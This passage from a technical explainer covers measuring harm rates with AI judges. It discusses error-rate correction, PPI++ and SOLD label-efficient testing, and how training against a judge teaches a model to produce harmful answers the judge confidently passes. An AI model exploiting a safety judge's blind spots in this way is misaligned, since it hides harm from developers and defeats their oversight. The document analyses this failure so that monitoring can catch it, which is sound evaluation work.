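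Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this problem occurs in practice. Fiedler measured $J=1-m-f$, a common summary of a judge's quality, on two language models' answers to exam questions. One judge had a $J$ of 0.18 on one model's biology answers and 0.53 on the other's, while the values for mathematics were 0.64 and 0.67. In one subject, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The bias from mismatched error rates grows as $1/J$, so Fiedler recommends checking $J$ separately for each model before using shared error rates.

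The estimator can also be imprecise even when the error rates are right. Suppose people label 333 random answers from Model C, about 50 of them harmful, and the judge scores another 4,000. Estimating $m$ and $f$ from the labels and correcting the judge's rate gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Using the harmful fraction of the 333 labeled answers alone gives a standard error of 2 points.

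A better estimator, PPI++, starts from the human count and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's harm rate on all answers and its harm rate on the labelled ones. It chooses the multiple that minimises the variance. With many judged answers, this would save about 46% of the labels for Model B and 10% for Model C. A bad judge then increases the number of labels needed instead of making the estimate wrong.

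Error rates estimated from labels collected before training can produce impossible results afterwards. In the example where training lowered the measured rate to 0.9%, the old error rates give a corrected harm rate of $-5.5\%$. The developer can at least tell from a clearly negative estimate that the error rates have changed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a system for customer transactions, although human reviewers confirmed 23, and no correction could recover them from the judge's output.

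Human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a developer treats them as the truth, the estimated rates describe how often the judge disagrees with the annotators. The correction doesn't account for harm that both the judge and the annotators miss.

### Refreshing the judge or adding a second one

Correcting the measured harm rate does not fix the training signal. To fix the signal, a developer can label a new sample of the current model's answers and retrain the judge on them. In the example with a true harm rate of 9.0%, 1,000 new labels would include about 90 harmful answers. The old judge misses about 82 of these, which makes them the right examples for retraining. If the new judge missed a random 20% of the harmful answers that the old one misses, and newly flagged 5% of harmless answers, strong further training could lower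 the harm rate to about 1.9%.

That calculation is optimistic because the new judge's errors would probably resemble the old one's. It also assumes that the new judge still recognises the harmful answers that training has already suppressed, so the older examples must stay in its training data. A judge tuned on few labels can also look more accurate than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 directories agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Each round of training also starts selecting for the new judge's errors, so the judge must be refreshed more than once.

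Another option is to keep a second judge out of training and use it only for measurement. Suppose it also has 5% false alarms and 20% misses, and its errors are independent of the first judge's. After training, it would report 11.7%, which the correction converts to the true 9.0%. The first judge would report 0.9%. If the second judge made all the same errors as the first, including false alarms, it would also report 0.9%. Choosing a second judge from a different developer or with a different base model may make shared errors less likely, but only human labels can show whether they are rare. Repeatedly using the second judge to choose between model versions also makes it less independent, because this selects for its errors too.

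### How many labels does it take to compare two versions?

With human labels alone, the number of answers needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. A standard calculation gives about 720 labelled answers per model for an 80% chance of distinguishing harm rates of 10% and 6% at the 5% significance level, and about 4,700 for rates of 1% and 0.5%.

A judge can reduce these numbers, but only within limits. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Dorner and colleagues that correcting a judge saves at most half the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The paper's own method, SOLD, saves labels by choosing which prompts to label and stopping as soon as the evidence is conclusive.

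SOLD decides whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or changed it by no more than a tolerance. For each prompt, the outcome is 1 if only the new version is right, $-1$ if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The judge predicts all outcomes in advance, and human labels correct the predictions. SOLD then bets against each hypothesis, such as "accuracy rose by no more than the tolerance", starting with a stake of 1, and rejects the hypothesis if the stake reaches 40. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable on average, so this happens with probability at most 1/40. A wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true hypotheses, each with probability at most 1/40, so the probability of a wrong decision is at most 5%, whenever labelling stops and however bad the judge is.

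Applying this to safety would mean replacing "right" with "harmless". The choice of which prompts to label would then matter especially, because training against a judge can leave harmful answers that the judge confidently passes. The usual design, Neyman allocation, minimises the variance of the estimate, so it rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident. But a single label that contradicts the judge on such a prompt could lose the whole stake, so the bets must stay small. SOLD labels a prompt more often the further its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

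Zhou, Xie and Liu simulated pools of 3,000 prompts, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, true changes of 0 to 11 points, and judges that were 84% to 99.9% accurate.

| Prompts on which the versions' answers differ | Labels per decision with SOLD |
|---|---|
| 15% | 23 to 159 |
| All | 128 to 1,535 |

The hardest case was a true change of 7 points when the answers differed on every prompt. SOLD needed 1,535 labels with the least accurate judge and 518 with the most accurate one. Neyman allocation needed more labels as the judge improved, from 1,426 at 93.3% accuracy to 2,743 at 99.9%.

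On two real question-answering datasets, the other methods needed on average between 1.3 and 9.5 times as many labels as SOLD, and no method made a wrong decision. These tests all concern accuracy. A 5-point tolerance would be too coarse for many safety decisions because it would treat a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 5% as negligible. A smaller tolerance generally requires more labels.
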